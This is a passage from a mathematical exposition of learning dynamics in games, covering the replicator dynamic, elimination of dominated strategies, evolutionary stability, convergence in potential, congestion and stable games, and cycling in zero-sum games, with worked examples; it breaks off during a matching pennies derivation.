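The planner's total gain is at most $(\log n)/\eta$ above the value of the game, which is the average payoff that optimal play guarantees. Some of this gain comes from the time the learner needs to abandon bad actions. If the planner has an optimal strategy to which only $r$ of the learner's $n$ actions are best replies, the gain approaches at least $\log(n/r)/\eta$ as the period of play grows.

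A learner who updates in rounds is easier to exploit. Take a game in which the learner earns 1 for matching the planner's choice of heads or tails and 0 otherwise, and let the planner alternate between the two. In odd rounds the learner's scores are level and the learner mixes evenly. After each heads, the learner leans towards heads just as the planner switches to tails. The total loss over $T$ rounds is

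$$\frac{T}{4}\tanh\frac{\eta}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

or 125 for $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$. This is almost exactly the discretisation error in the regret bound. Against a continuous-time learner, the same alternation gains nothing over a full cycle, because the learner's strategy returns to an even split and the regret formula gives zero. Assos and colleagues prove that $\eta T/8$, on this payoff scale, is the most that a planner can gain from the learner's use of rounds.

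Outside zero-sum games, the order of the planner's actions can matter. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) gives a small example. The planner chooses between "train" and "harvest", and the learner between left and right. If the planner trains, it gets a payoff of 0, and the learner gets 1 for choosing right. If the planner harvests, it gets 1 if the learner chooses right, and the learner gets 0 either way.

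If the planner trains for a time $\tau$ and then harvests until $T$, the planner's payoff is

$$\frac{T-\tau}{1+e^{-\eta\tau}}.$$

When $\eta T$ is at most 2, the best plan is to harvest from the start. Otherwise, the planner does better by training the learner first. With $\eta = 1$ and $T = 10$, the planner should train for about 1.95 units of time, which earns 7.05 in total, compared with 5.74 for the best constant mixed strategy. The learner's regret under this training plan is only 0.56, because the learner's choices no longer affect its own payoff once harvesting begins.

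When both players have two actions, the planner never needs more than one switch. With more actions, even estimating the planner's best total payoff can be computationally hard. Overman proves this for rank-1 games, in which the sum of the two players' payoffs is a number for the row times a number for the column. Efficient algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium in these games, but unless P = NP, none can always estimate the planner's best total payoff against a replicator learner to within 0.1, even if the planner has to use a constant strategy. The proof encodes a graph in the payoffs so that the best total determines the size of the graph's largest clique, a set of nodes all connected to one another.

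## Which strategies die out, and which equilibria are stable?

The replicator dynamic eliminates strictly dominated actions, which low regret alone doesn't guarantee. The proof needs only the identity for ratios,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_a}{x_b} = v_a - v_b.$$

If action $b$ strictly dominates action $a$ in a finite game, its advantage has a smallest value $\delta > 0$, and integrating the identity gives

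$$x_a(t) \;\le\; \frac{x_a(0)}{x_b(0)}\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

In the earlier coordination game with a lower-payoff copy of each action, the ratio of A⁻ to A falls to a hundredth of its initial value in 46 units of time if the payoff of A⁻ is 0.1 less than that of A.

### Mixtures, repeated elimination and weak dominance

An action can be worse than a mixture of others without being worse than any one of them. Suppose a player has these payoffs:

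| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 |

An even mix of top and middle earns 1.5 against any opponent, which is 0.5 more than bottom. The identity for ratios holds for top and for middle, and averaging the two versions gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\log x_{\text{bottom}} - \tfrac12\log x_{\text{top}} - \tfrac12\log x_{\text{middle}}\Big) = -\tfrac12.$$

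If all three actions start with equal probability, then $x_{\text{bottom}} = \sqrt{x_{\text{top}}\,x_{\text{middle}}}\;e^{-t/2}$. The square root is at most 1/2, so bottom's probability is below 0.4% at $t = 10$. For any mixture $p$ that beats action $a$ by at least $\delta$, the same calculation gives $\log x_a(t) \le C - \delta t$, where $C$ depends only on the starting point.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also consider dominated mixed strategies. For these, extinction means that the smallest probability among the actions in the mixture goes to zero. The action with the smallest probability may change over time.

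Once dominated actions have nearly disappeared, other actions may become inferior too. Suppose up always earns player 1 1 point more than down. Player 2 earns 1 for left against up, 3 for right against down, and 0 otherwise. Right is a good reply to down, so nothing dominates it at first. If player 1 starts by playing down with probability 0.9 and player 2 starts with an even split, the probability of right rises to about 99% by $t = 3.3$. By then the probability of down has dropped to 1/4, and left becomes the better action. Right falls back to 50% by about $t = 9.2$ and then dies out.

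The general proof handles one round of elimination at a time. Once the actions eliminated so far are rare enough, all payoffs are close to those of the smaller game without them, so an action dominated by a margin of $\delta$ in the smaller game is worse by at least $\delta/2$ in the full game. From then on, its probability decays exponentially. Unlike the first round, later rounds work only if the other players also drop their dominated actions.

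An action can survive if it is only weakly dominated, meaning that the better action never earns less but sometimes earns the same. Suppose $a$ and $b$ earn the same when the opponent plays left, and $b$ earns 1 more when the opponent plays right. The log of the odds of $b$ against $a$ then grows by the integral of the opponent's probability of playing right. If right always earns the opponent 1 less than left and starts at 50%, this integral converges to $\log 2$. A player who starts with an even split therefore approaches odds of only 2 to 1, playing $a$ one third of the time. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that a weakly dominated strategy can survive only if every combination of opponents' actions against which it does worse dies out.

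### A variant in which dominant actions disappear

These results assume that $v_a$ is the expected payoff of action $a$. If $A_{ak}$ is the payoff of $a$ against the opponent's action $k$, and $q_k$ is the probability of $k$, then $v_a = \sum_k A_{ak}\,q_k$. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, keep the replicator equation but replace this payoff with

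$$v_a = \sum_k A_{ak}\log q_k.$$

If $b$ strictly dominates $a$, every difference $A_{bk} - A_{ak}$ is positive. As long as the opponent mixes, every $\log q_k$ is negative, so $v_b < v_a$ and $b$ loses probability to the dominated action $a$.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. With expected payoffs, the odds of cooperation fall by at least a factor of $e$ per unit of time, but with logarithmic payoffs they rise by at least a factor of 6.75, and both players end up cooperating.

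The variant models a person who plans before acting and weighs each action by Bayes' rule. It treats an action as a hypothesis about how often the opponent will do various things, with the payoffs as the predicted counts. A hypothesis that predicts more events has a lower likelihood, so higher payoffs count against an action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't present the variant as a better way to reason, because the same reversal leads to mutual defection in games where cooperation is dominant. For two players with two actions each, they prove that the reversal occurs only in games with a dominant action. Coordination games and games in which the players want to choose differently keep their general pattern.

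Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast this with a result by Lorens Imhof, in which random shocks to growth rates let a dominated strategy survive. Such shocks lower a type's average logarithmic growth by half their variance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defection's advantage is at most 2, so cooperators take over if the shock variance for defectors exceeds that for cooperators by more than 4.

### The folk theorem

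A state is Lyapunov stable if play that starts close enough to it stays as close as we like. It is attracting if all play that starts close enough converges to it, and asymptotically stable if it has both properties. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, summarise how these notions relate to Nash equilibrium in what they call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
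- If play starts with every action in use and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every Lyapunov stable state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

Nash equilibria are rest points because every action in use earns the average payoff there. Pure states that aren't equilibria, such as a population of only cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, are also rest points. But if one individual in a thousand defects, defectors make up half the population by $t = 3.7$.

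If play starts with every action in use, any state it converges to must be a Nash equilibrium, and so must any Lyapunov stable state. Suppose $x^*$ isn't a Nash equilibrium. Then some player uses an action $a$ at $x^*$ although another action $b$ earns more. By continuity, $b$ earns at least $\delta > 0$ more than $a$ throughout a small neighbourhood of $x^*$. If play stayed in this neighbourhood forever, with every action in use, the probability of $a$ would decay to zero. But $a$ has positive probability at $x^*$, so this decay would take play out of the neighbourhood. Play therefore can't stay near $x^*$, which rules out both convergence and Lyapunov stability.

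For a strict equilibrium, we can track the ratio of each non-equilibrium action's probability to that of the same player's equilibrium action. As long as all these ratios are below some small number $r$, every non-equilibrium action earns less than the equilibrium action by at least a fixed amount. The ratios therefore fall, so they stay below $r$ and decay exponentially to zero.

Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that none of the four converses holds. For example, the mixed equilibrium of the A/B game is a Nash equilibrium, but a single population moves away from it. The mixed equilibrium of the zero-sum version is Lyapunov stable but not attracting. Some mixed equilibria attract a single population, although no mixed equilibrium is strict.

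### How relative entropy changes

The relative entropy $D(p\,\|\,x)$ shows whether play approaches a mixed strategy $p$. Only its terms $-p_a\log x_a$ change over time, and the replicator equation gives their derivatives:

$$\frac{d}{dt}D(p\,\|\,x) = -\sum_a p_a\Big(v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big) = \sum_b x_b v_b - \sum_a p_a v_a.$$

This is the player's current payoff minus what $p$ would earn at the same moment. The player therefore moves closer to $p$, as measured by $D$, exactly when $p$ would earn more. Integrating over time shows that the regret against $p$ equals $D(p\,\|\,x(0)) - D(p\,\|\,x(T))$, which extends the earlier regret formula from pure actions to mixtures.

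### Evolutionary stability in one population

The payoff of strategy $p$ in a population with shares $x$ is $u(p, x) = \sum_a p_a v_a(x)$. A strategy $x^*$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $p$, either $u(x^*, x^*) > u(p, x^*)$, or the two sides are equal and $u(x^*, p) > u(p, p)$. A small group of mutants who play $p$ then does worse than the residents, who play $x^*$. Mutants mostly meet residents, so their rare encounters with each other matter only if the payoffs against $x^*$ are equal.

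*Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) describes the equivalent condition that $u(x^*, x) > u(x, x)$ for every other population state $x$ near $x^*$. By the identity above, $D(x^*\,\|\,x)$ then falls whenever the population is near but not at $x^*$, so $x^*$ is asymptotically stable. If $x^*$ is interior and individuals meet in random pairs, all actions earn the same payoff against $x^*$. Every $p$ therefore ties with $x^*$ and has to satisfy the second condition, so the inequality holds for every $x \neq x^*$ and $x^*$ attracts every population in which all strategies are present.

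The Hawk–Dove game is the standard example. Two animals compete for a resource worth 2. Two Doves share it, a Dove leaves it to a Hawk, and two Hawks fight and lose 1 each on average.

| | Other is a Hawk | Other is a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share $h$ of the population are Hawks, then a Hawk earns $2 - 3h$ and a Dove $1 - h$, so

$$\dot h = h(1-h)(1-2h).$$

Hawks spread when they are in the minority and decline when they are in the majority. A population that starts with 10% Hawks has 28% at $t = 2$ and 49.6% at $t = 10$. The relative entropy from the even mix to the current population changes at the rate $-2(h-\tfrac12)^2$, which is negative except at $h = 1/2$.

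An equilibrium can attract the population without being evolutionarily stable. One example is a rock–paper–scissors game in which every defeat loses 1, rock earns 2 for beating scissors, scissors earns 2 for beating paper, and paper earns only 0.5 for beating rock. Hofbauer and Sigmund give Christopher Zeeman's criterion for such games: the interior equilibrium attracts every population that starts with all three strategies in use if and only if the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses. Here the products are 2 and 1, so the population converges to about 52% rock, 30% paper and 19% scissors. But a mutant group with slightly more rock and less paper does better than the residents, so this mixture isn't evolutionarily stable, and the relative entropy from it rises along parts of the path.

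Avramopoulos proves that, in discrete time, linear multiplicative weights converges to an evolutionarily stable strategy from nearby starting points if the step size is suitable in each round. With unsuitable step sizes, the population can behave chaotically.

### Two populations and the volume argument

Now let the Hawks and Doves of one population meet only members of another. Write $h_1$ and $h_2$ for the shares of Hawks in the two populations, and $z_i = \log\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}$ for the log-odds of being a Hawk. Then

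$$\dot z_1 = 1 - 2h_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = 1 - 2h_1.$$

When more than half of one population plays Hawk, Dove is the better strategy in the other population. As Hawks become less common there, Hawk becomes the better strategy in the first population, and its share rises further. Any initial difference between the two populations therefore grows. In the next table, the single population starts with 51% Hawks, and the two separate populations start with 51% and 49%.

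| Time | Single population | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Almost every starting point leads to all Hawks in one population and all Doves in the other. The Hawks then earn 2 and the Doves 0. Two populations that start with the same share of Hawks converge to the even mix, since they behave like a single population, but any initial difference, however small, prevents this.

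No interior equilibrium can be asymptotically stable when the players are separate, whatever the game. To see why, choose one reference action for each player, and let $z_{i,a}$ be the score of action $a$ minus the score of player $i$'s reference action. Its rate of change is a difference between two of player $i$'s payoffs. These payoffs depend on the other players' strategies but not on player $i$'s own, so

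$$\frac{\partial \dot z_{i,a}}{\partial z_{i,a}} = 0 \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

The sum of these derivatives is the divergence of the flow. By Liouville's formula, the volume of a set of points moving with the flow changes at a rate equal to the integral of the divergence over the set. The divergence here is zero, so the set's volume, measured in score-difference coordinates, never changes. In the Hawk–Dove game near the even mix, a small square of starting points stretches by $e^{t/2}$ along one diagonal and shrinks by $e^{-t/2}$ along the other.

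An interior equilibrium corresponds to a single finite point in these coordinates. If it were asymptotically stable, the flow would eventually carry a small enough ball around this point into a ball of half the radius. This is impossible because the flow preserves volume. The argument fails for a single population because $v$ then depends on the population's own shares. In Hawk–Dove, $\dot z = 1 - 2h$ falls as $z$ rises, so intervals of starting points shrink, while in the single-population A/B game they expand.

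Ethan Akin first found this property for the replicator dynamic, using a special measure of volume on the strategies. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, show that it holds on the scores under every regulariser in the family discussed earlier. Their proof that interior equilibria can't attract nearby paths uses Poincaré recurrence, which means that almost every path returns close to its starting point.

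Play can converge to a strict equilibrium even though volume is conserved, because the score differences go to infinity as it converges. An interval of log-odds from 0 to 1 covers probabilities from 50% to 73%. The interval from 10 to 11 has the same length but covers only 0.003 percentage points.

The remaining cases are equilibria on the boundary that aren't strict. If at least one player mixes, we can remove the actions that the equilibrium doesn't use. Unused actions stay unused under the replicator dynamic, so play in the smaller game follows the same equation. The equilibrium is interior there, so the volume argument applies. If nobody mixes but some player has another best reply, every mixture of the two best replies is also a rest point, so play that starts at one stays there. For separate players, the asymptotically stable states of the replicator dynamic are therefore exactly the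 strict equilibria. Larger sets can also attract play, and *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) relates their stability to the deviations that lead out of them.

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the equivalence to players who learn in rounds from noisy payoffs, or only from the payoffs of the actions they take. In that setting, an equilibrium is strict if and only if it is stable and attracting with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

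If players discount old payoffs at a rate $T$, volume is no longer preserved, because each score difference contributes $-T$ to the divergence. With two players and two actions each, areas shrink like $e^{-2Tt}$, which allows the discounted players in the earlier zero-sum example to spiral into a mixed state. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) gives conditions under which players can also settle near certain mixed equilibria by repeatedly moving part of the way towards a smoothed best reply to current play. As the smoothing $\beta$ goes to zero, the resting point approaches the equilibrium, but the steps must also shrink, to at most a constant times $\beta^2$.

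## In which games does play converge to equilibrium?

A strict equilibrium attracts play that starts nearby, but play that starts further away may end up elsewhere or never settle. To prove convergence from distant starting points, it helps to find a quantity that moves in only one direction along every path. In potential games, the potential always rises until play comes to rest. In stable games, which include zero-sum games and many traffic models, the relative entropy from an equilibrium never rises, though it may stay constant.

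### Why the potential rises

In a potential game, a single function $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who deviates. When players mix, let $\Phi(x)$ be its expected value. The derivative of $\Phi$ with respect to $x_{i,a}$ is then $v_{i,a}$, up to a term that is the same for all of player $i$'s actions. This term has no effect, because changes in a player's probabilities sum to zero. Along the replicator dynamic,

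$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i\sum_a v_{i,a}\,\dot x_{i,a} = \sum_i\sum_a x_{i,a}\,(v_{i,a}-\bar v_i)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

where $\bar v_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of payoffs across that player's actions. The sum is zero only if all the actions that each player uses earn the same, which makes the state a rest point. If players learn at different rates, each variance gains a factor $\eta_i$ and the potential still rises.

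For a single population, a potential is a function $f$ whose derivative with respect to $x_a$ is $v_a$. If individuals meet in random pairs and both members of a pair always earn the same payoff, $f$ is half the average payoff, so the average payoff rises at twice the variance of payoffs. This is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection from 1930, according to which selection among genes increases a population's average fitness.

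In other potential games, payoffs can fall while the potential rises. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section has a potential of 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Players who start by mostly cooperating raise the potential from near 0 to 3, while their payoffs drop from about 3 each to 1.

Sorin explains that every path approaches the set of rest points, since the potential can't rise forever. But if the rest points form a continuous curve, a path might keep drifting along it and never converge. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, rule this out for congestion games with linear costs and for networks of players who each play coordination games with their neighbours. They use the potential to show that a path approaches the set of rest points, and relative entropy to show that it settles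 on one of them.

### Steepest ascent in the Shahshahani metric

*Riemannian game dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) derives the replicator dynamic from a trade-off between gains and costs of motion. Let $z$ be the velocity of the population shares $x$, with components that sum to zero. The gain is $\sum_a v_a z_a$ and the cost is $\tfrac12\sum_a z_a^2/x_a$, so the same change in share has a higher cost for a rare strategy than for a common one. The velocity that maximizes gain minus cost makes $v_a - z_a/x_a$ the same for every strategy, which gives the replicator equation, $z_a = x_a(v_a-\bar v)$. With a cost of $\tfrac12\sum_a z_a^2$, the same calculation gives the projection dynamic.

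The cost also defines a measure of length, the Shahshahani metric, in which the squared length of $z$ is $\sum_a z_a^2/x_a$. In a potential game, the gain from motion is the rate at which the potential rises. The replicator dynamic therefore moves in the direction of steepest ascent, the one that raises the potential most per unit of Shahshahani length. The two dynamics compare as follows for the earlier shares $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ and payoffs $(2,\,1,\,0)$.

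| Dynamic | Velocity | Rise per unit of ordinary length | Rise per unit of Shahshahani length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (1, 0, −1) | 1.414 | 0.756 |
| Replicator | (0.26, 0.09, −0.35) | 1.370 | 0.781 |

Motoo Kimura proposed in 1958 that natural selection increases average fitness at the maximum possible rate. This depends on how one measures the size of a change, and Siavash Shahshahani and Ethan Akin supplied a measure in 1979 under which it is true.

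In any game, each player who follows the replicator dynamic climbs their own payoff function in this sense, as *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) describes. Potential games are special because these separate climbs add up to the ascent of one function. In Matching Pennies, by contrast, each player's climb lowers the other's payoff, and play cycles.

### How the starting point selects an equilibrium

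Steepest ascent can end at a local maximum that is well below the highest one. In the single-population A/B game, where two A-players earn 2 each and two B-players earn 1 each, the potential is

$$f(x) = x^2 + \tfrac12(1-x)^2,$$

with $x$ for the share of A. It equals 1/2 when everyone plays B, falls to 1/3 at $x = 1/3$, and rises to 1 when everyone plays A. The population can't cross the low point at one third, because that would require the potential to fall.

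The equation $\dot x = x(1-x)(3x-1)$ has an exact solution, in which

$$\frac{|3x-1|^3}{x^2(1-x)} = K e^{2t}$$

and the starting share determines $K$. A population that starts with 34% A-players has 99% at $t = 7.9$. One that starts with 33% has only 1% at $t = 10.2$, and its members end up earning half as much. If we draw the starting share uniformly at random, A wins with probability 2/3.

With two separate players, the boundary is a curve. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of A, and suppose that they learn at the same rate. As shown earlier, the relative entropies of the two players from the interior equilibrium then change at the same speed, so their difference stays constant. Play reaches the interior equilibrium only if the difference is zero and the players start on opposite sides of 1/3, or both exactly at it. These starting points satisfy

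$$p^2 + pq + q^2 - 2(p+q) + 1 = 0.$$

Above this curve both players converge to A, and below it both converge to B. The region above the curve has an area of $(9+2\sqrt3\,\pi)/27$, or about 0.736.

Panageas and Piliouras obtain the same number for the Stag Hunt. In one version of this game, hunting stag earns 3 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 2. If the other player hunts hare with probability $h$, hare earns $3h-1$ more than stag. This equals A's advantage over B when the other player chooses A with probability $h$, so hare takes the place of A. About 74% of starting points therefore lead both players to hunt hare, although both would earn more if they both hunted stag. In symmetric coordination games with two actions, more starting points lead to the equilibrium whose action earns more against an opponent who plays each action with equal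 probability.

Panageas and Piliouras use these areas to measure how well players do on average. From a random start, each player of the A/B game ends up with an expected payoff of 1.74, compared with 2 in the better equilibrium and 1 in the worse. The ratio of the best payoff to the average one is 1.15. They show that this ratio is at most about 1.21 in a family of coordination games where the ratio of the best payoff to the worst grows without limit.

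In the A/B game, the starting points that lead to the interior equilibrium lie on a curve, which has zero area. Panageas and Piliouras generalise this to the congestion and network games in which they prove convergence. They show that all starting points except a set of measure zero lead to linearly stable equilibria, where small deviations don't grow exponentially. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) describes a related result by Ruta Mehta and colleagues for a discrete form of the replicator dynamic in two-player coordination games. If no payoff occurs twice in the same row or column, almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium, even when the game has infinitely many equilibria.

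### Congestion and routing games

In a congestion game, players choose among sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. The game is atomic if it has a finite number of players. Suppose we add drivers to each road one at a time and sum the delay each driver faces when added. A driver who changes route changes this total by exactly the change in their own delay, so the negative of the total is a potential.

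Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, prove that multiplicative weights lead to equilibria they call weakly stable. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, when any one randomising player is fixed on a single action from their mix, every other randomising player remains indifferent among all the actions in their own mix. Pure equilibria are weakly stable because nobody randomises.

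Suppose two drivers each choose one of two roads, and the cost of a road is its number of users. If both choose at random, each has an expected cost of 1.5. Fixing one driver on the first road makes the other strictly prefer the second, so the random equilibrium fails the test. From almost every starting point, the dynamic leads the drivers to separate roads, at a cost of 1 each. With $N$ drivers and $N$ such roads, random choice would put on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ drivers on the busiest road, but the dynamic almost always leads to one driver per road.

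When the costs on each road are independent random draws, Kleinberg and colleagues show that with probability 1 every weakly stable equilibrium is pure. Low regret alone would not guarantee outcomes this good, since congestion games can have correlated equilibria that are exponentially worse than any Nash equilibrium. Players may use different learning rates, but all must be small. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) shows that exponential weights with large steps can cycle or become chaotic even in congestion games.

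Traffic models often replace individual drivers with a continuous flow, in which no single driver affects the costs. For this setting, Krichene and colleagues use the function

$$V = \sum_r \int_0^{\phi_r} c_r(u)\,du,$$

where $\phi_r$ is the flow on road $r$ and $c_r$ is its cost. Because payoffs are negative costs, $V$ falls where a potential would rise. They assume that costs are non-negative, have bounded slopes and never fall as traffic increases. This last assumption makes $V$ convex, so it has no local minima other than its global ones, and these are exactly the Nash equilibria.

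A trajectory that approaches the rest points of this game could still, in principle, approach one that isn't an equilibrium. In an example by Krichene and colleagues, one group of travellers can take a direct road whose travel time is 2 plus the flow on it. At equilibrium nobody takes this road, because the group's other two routes have travel times of about 1.14. But if the whole group starts on the direct road, everyone stays there, with a travel time of 3.

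The regret bound excludes such outcomes when every route starts with some traffic. Consider one population with $n$ routes and an even start, and let $x^*$ be an equilibrium. Since $V$ is convex, $V(x)-V(x^*)$ is at most the current average cost minus the cost that $x^*$ would have at current prices. Integrating this difference over time gives the regret against $x^*$, which never exceeds $\log n$. And since $V$ never rises,

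$$V(x(T)) - V(x^*) \;\le\; \frac{\log n}{T}.$$

The population therefore approaches the set of equilibria. With ten routes, $V$ is within 0.023 of its minimum by $T = 100$.

In discrete time, $V$ may rise from one round to the next. Krichene and colleagues use the corresponding inequality to show that, for any algorithm with vanishing regret, the time average of play converges to the set of equilibria. Play itself also converges if we ignore a set of rounds whose share of the total, weighted by step size, vanishes. Under exponential weights with suitably shrinking steps, play converges without such exceptions. The proof applies, for example, if all travellers in a group start with the same probabilities and follow the same rule. Krichene and colleagues assume throughout that everyone learns the cost of every route, including those they didn't take, which a traffic service could publish.

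### Stable games

A game is stable if, for any two states $x$ and $x'$,

$$\sum_a \big(v_a(x')-v_a(x)\big)(x'_a-x_a) \;\le\; 0,$$

with a sum over players or populations if there are several. Sorin calls such games dissipative, and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call them contractive. Roughly, strategies that gain users become less attractive relative to those that lose users. Crowded roads have this property, and the Hawk–Dove game does too in a single population, because Hawks do worse as they become more common. The A/B game does not, because A becomes more attractive as it spreads.

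Let $x^*$ be an equilibrium of a stable game. No strategy earns more than $x^*$ when the population is at $x^*$, and the inequality extends this to every other state:

$$\sum_a (x^*_a - x_a)\,v_a(x) \;\ge\; \sum_a (x^*_a-x_a)\,v_a(x^*) \;\ge\; 0.$$

By the identity from the previous section, the left side of the inequality is the rate at which the relative entropy from $x^*$ to $x$ falls, so the relative entropy never rises. Avramopoulos (2014), in *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, points out that some games satisfy the inequality without being stable. The argument works for them as well.

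If the defining inequality is strict whenever $x \neq x'$, the equilibrium is unique and the relative entropy falls until play reaches it. All play that starts with every strategy in use then converges. Without strictness, play may only remain bounded. Rock–paper–scissors in a single population shows the difference. If a win earns $w$ and a loss costs $l$, the relative entropy from the even mix changes at the rate

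$$-\frac{w-l}{2}\sum_a\big(x_a-\tfrac13\big)^2.$$

The population converges to the even mix if $w > l$ and moves away from it if $w < l$. If $w = l$, the relative entropy is constant and the population circles forever. For example, if it starts at $(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.2)$, each share swings between 12.6% and 60%.

Play can still converge in a stable game that isn't strictly stable if the game also has a potential. In the traffic model, several distributions of traffic may be equilibria. Since $V$ approaches its minimum, the population comes arbitrarily close to at least one of them. The relative entropy from that equilibrium then becomes arbitrarily small, and since it can't rise again, the population converges to that equilibrium.

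Finite games between separate players are never strictly stable. If only one player changes strategy, neither that player's payoff vector nor the other players' strategies change, so every term in the sum is zero. This agrees with the volume argument in the previous section. Strict stability requires a population that plays against itself, or payoffs that depend on a group's own choices, as in traffic.

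Changing the learning rule can make play converge in games where the replicator dynamic only circles the equilibrium. In *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games*, Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) add a second signal, such as a weighted average of recent payoffs, to the cumulative payoffs before applying the softmax. They prove that play that starts near the equilibrium converges to it if the system producing this signal is stable and strictly passive. Passivity is a term from control theory, and a passive physical system can't give out more energy than it has taken in.

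The condition is close to necessary. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) proves that for any added system that isn't passive, there is a strictly stable game whose interior equilibrium becomes unstable. It also identifies games with isolated interior equilibria that no rule in a broad class of such rules can stabilise. Discounting old payoffs avoids this limit, but play then generally settles at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

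### Testing a particular starting point

Many games are neither potential games nor stable. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for these cases. The test takes a two-player game, a starting point and a strict pure equilibrium as the target. If it succeeds, play from that starting point converges to the target, though play may also converge when the test fails.

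In the basic version, let $X$ be the log of the ratio between the row player's probability of the target action and that of their most likely alternative. Define $Y$ in the same way for the column player. Let $F(Y)$ be the smallest advantage that the row player's target action can have over any alternative, given $Y$, and let $G(X)$ be the same for the column player. Then

$$\dot X \ge F(Y), \qquad \dot Y \ge G(X).$$

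Neither $F$ nor $G$ ever decreases, because a player's target action looks better the more likely the other player is to choose theirs. Suppose $G$ becomes positive above a threshold $X_0$ and $F$ above a threshold $Y_0$. If both players start above their thresholds, both ratios grow forever. Hirota's test also covers some cases where only one player does:

$$E = \int_{X_0}^{X} |G(s)|\,ds + \int_{Y_0}^{Y}|F(s)|\,ds \;>\; 0.$$

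The integral for a player below the threshold is negative. In the worst case, where $\dot X = F(Y)$ and $\dot Y = G(X)$, $E$ stays constant while one player is above the threshold and the other is below it. So if $E$ is positive, the player below the threshold crosses it before the other player falls below it.

In the A/B game with A as the target, each integral is three times that player's relative entropy from the interior equilibrium, negated if the player chooses A with probability below 1/3. The test then identifies exactly the starting points that lead to A, as it does in every two-by-two coordination game with two strict equilibria.

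Hirota's main example adds a fourth action to rock–paper–scissors. Both players earn 2 if they both choose it and 0 if only one does. The game has no potential, because profitable deviations can form a cycle. Suppose the row player initially chooses the fourth action with probability 10% and the column player with probability 96%. The fourth action initially earns the column player less than any other, so its probability falls. But $E$ is about 1.18 for the example's starting mixes, so both players end up choosing the fourth action.

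The test becomes much less informative as the number of actions grows. Hirota drew 100 random games of each size, all with at least one strict pure equilibrium, and simulated play from 2,000 starting points in each game. The last column counts the starting points that pass at least one of 16 versions of the test, each weighting the alternative actions differently.

| Actions per player | Play reaches the target | Basic test succeeds | At least one version succeeds |
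|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Any path that converges to the target eventually passes the test, so one can repeat the test as play continues. In games with four to six actions, the 16 versions together typically took about 40% as long to certify convergence as both players took to cross their thresholds.

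Hirota extends the test to exponential weights with a fixed step size. For the starting point in the main example, the proof requires a step of at most about 0.06. The simulations suggest that larger steps often work too, even when players respond to each other's sampled actions instead of mixed strategies. Play reached the target in all 4,000 runs with a step of 0.1 and in 94.5% of runs with a step of 1.

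## What happens in zero-sum games?

Zero-sum games are stable games, so the players' total relative entropy from an equilibrium never rises. If the equilibrium is interior, the total stays constant. Play then circles the equilibrium without getting closer, but the time average of play converges.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 to player 2 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

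Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1 earns $2y-1$ from heads and $1-2y$ from tails, so heads has an advantage of $4y-2$. For player 2 the advantage is $-(4x-2)$. The replicator equations are therefore

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(4y-2), \qquad \dot y = -y(1-y)(4x-2).$$

From these equations,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\big(x(1-x)\big) = -2(2x-1)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\big(y(1-y)\big) = 2(2x-1)(2y-1).$$

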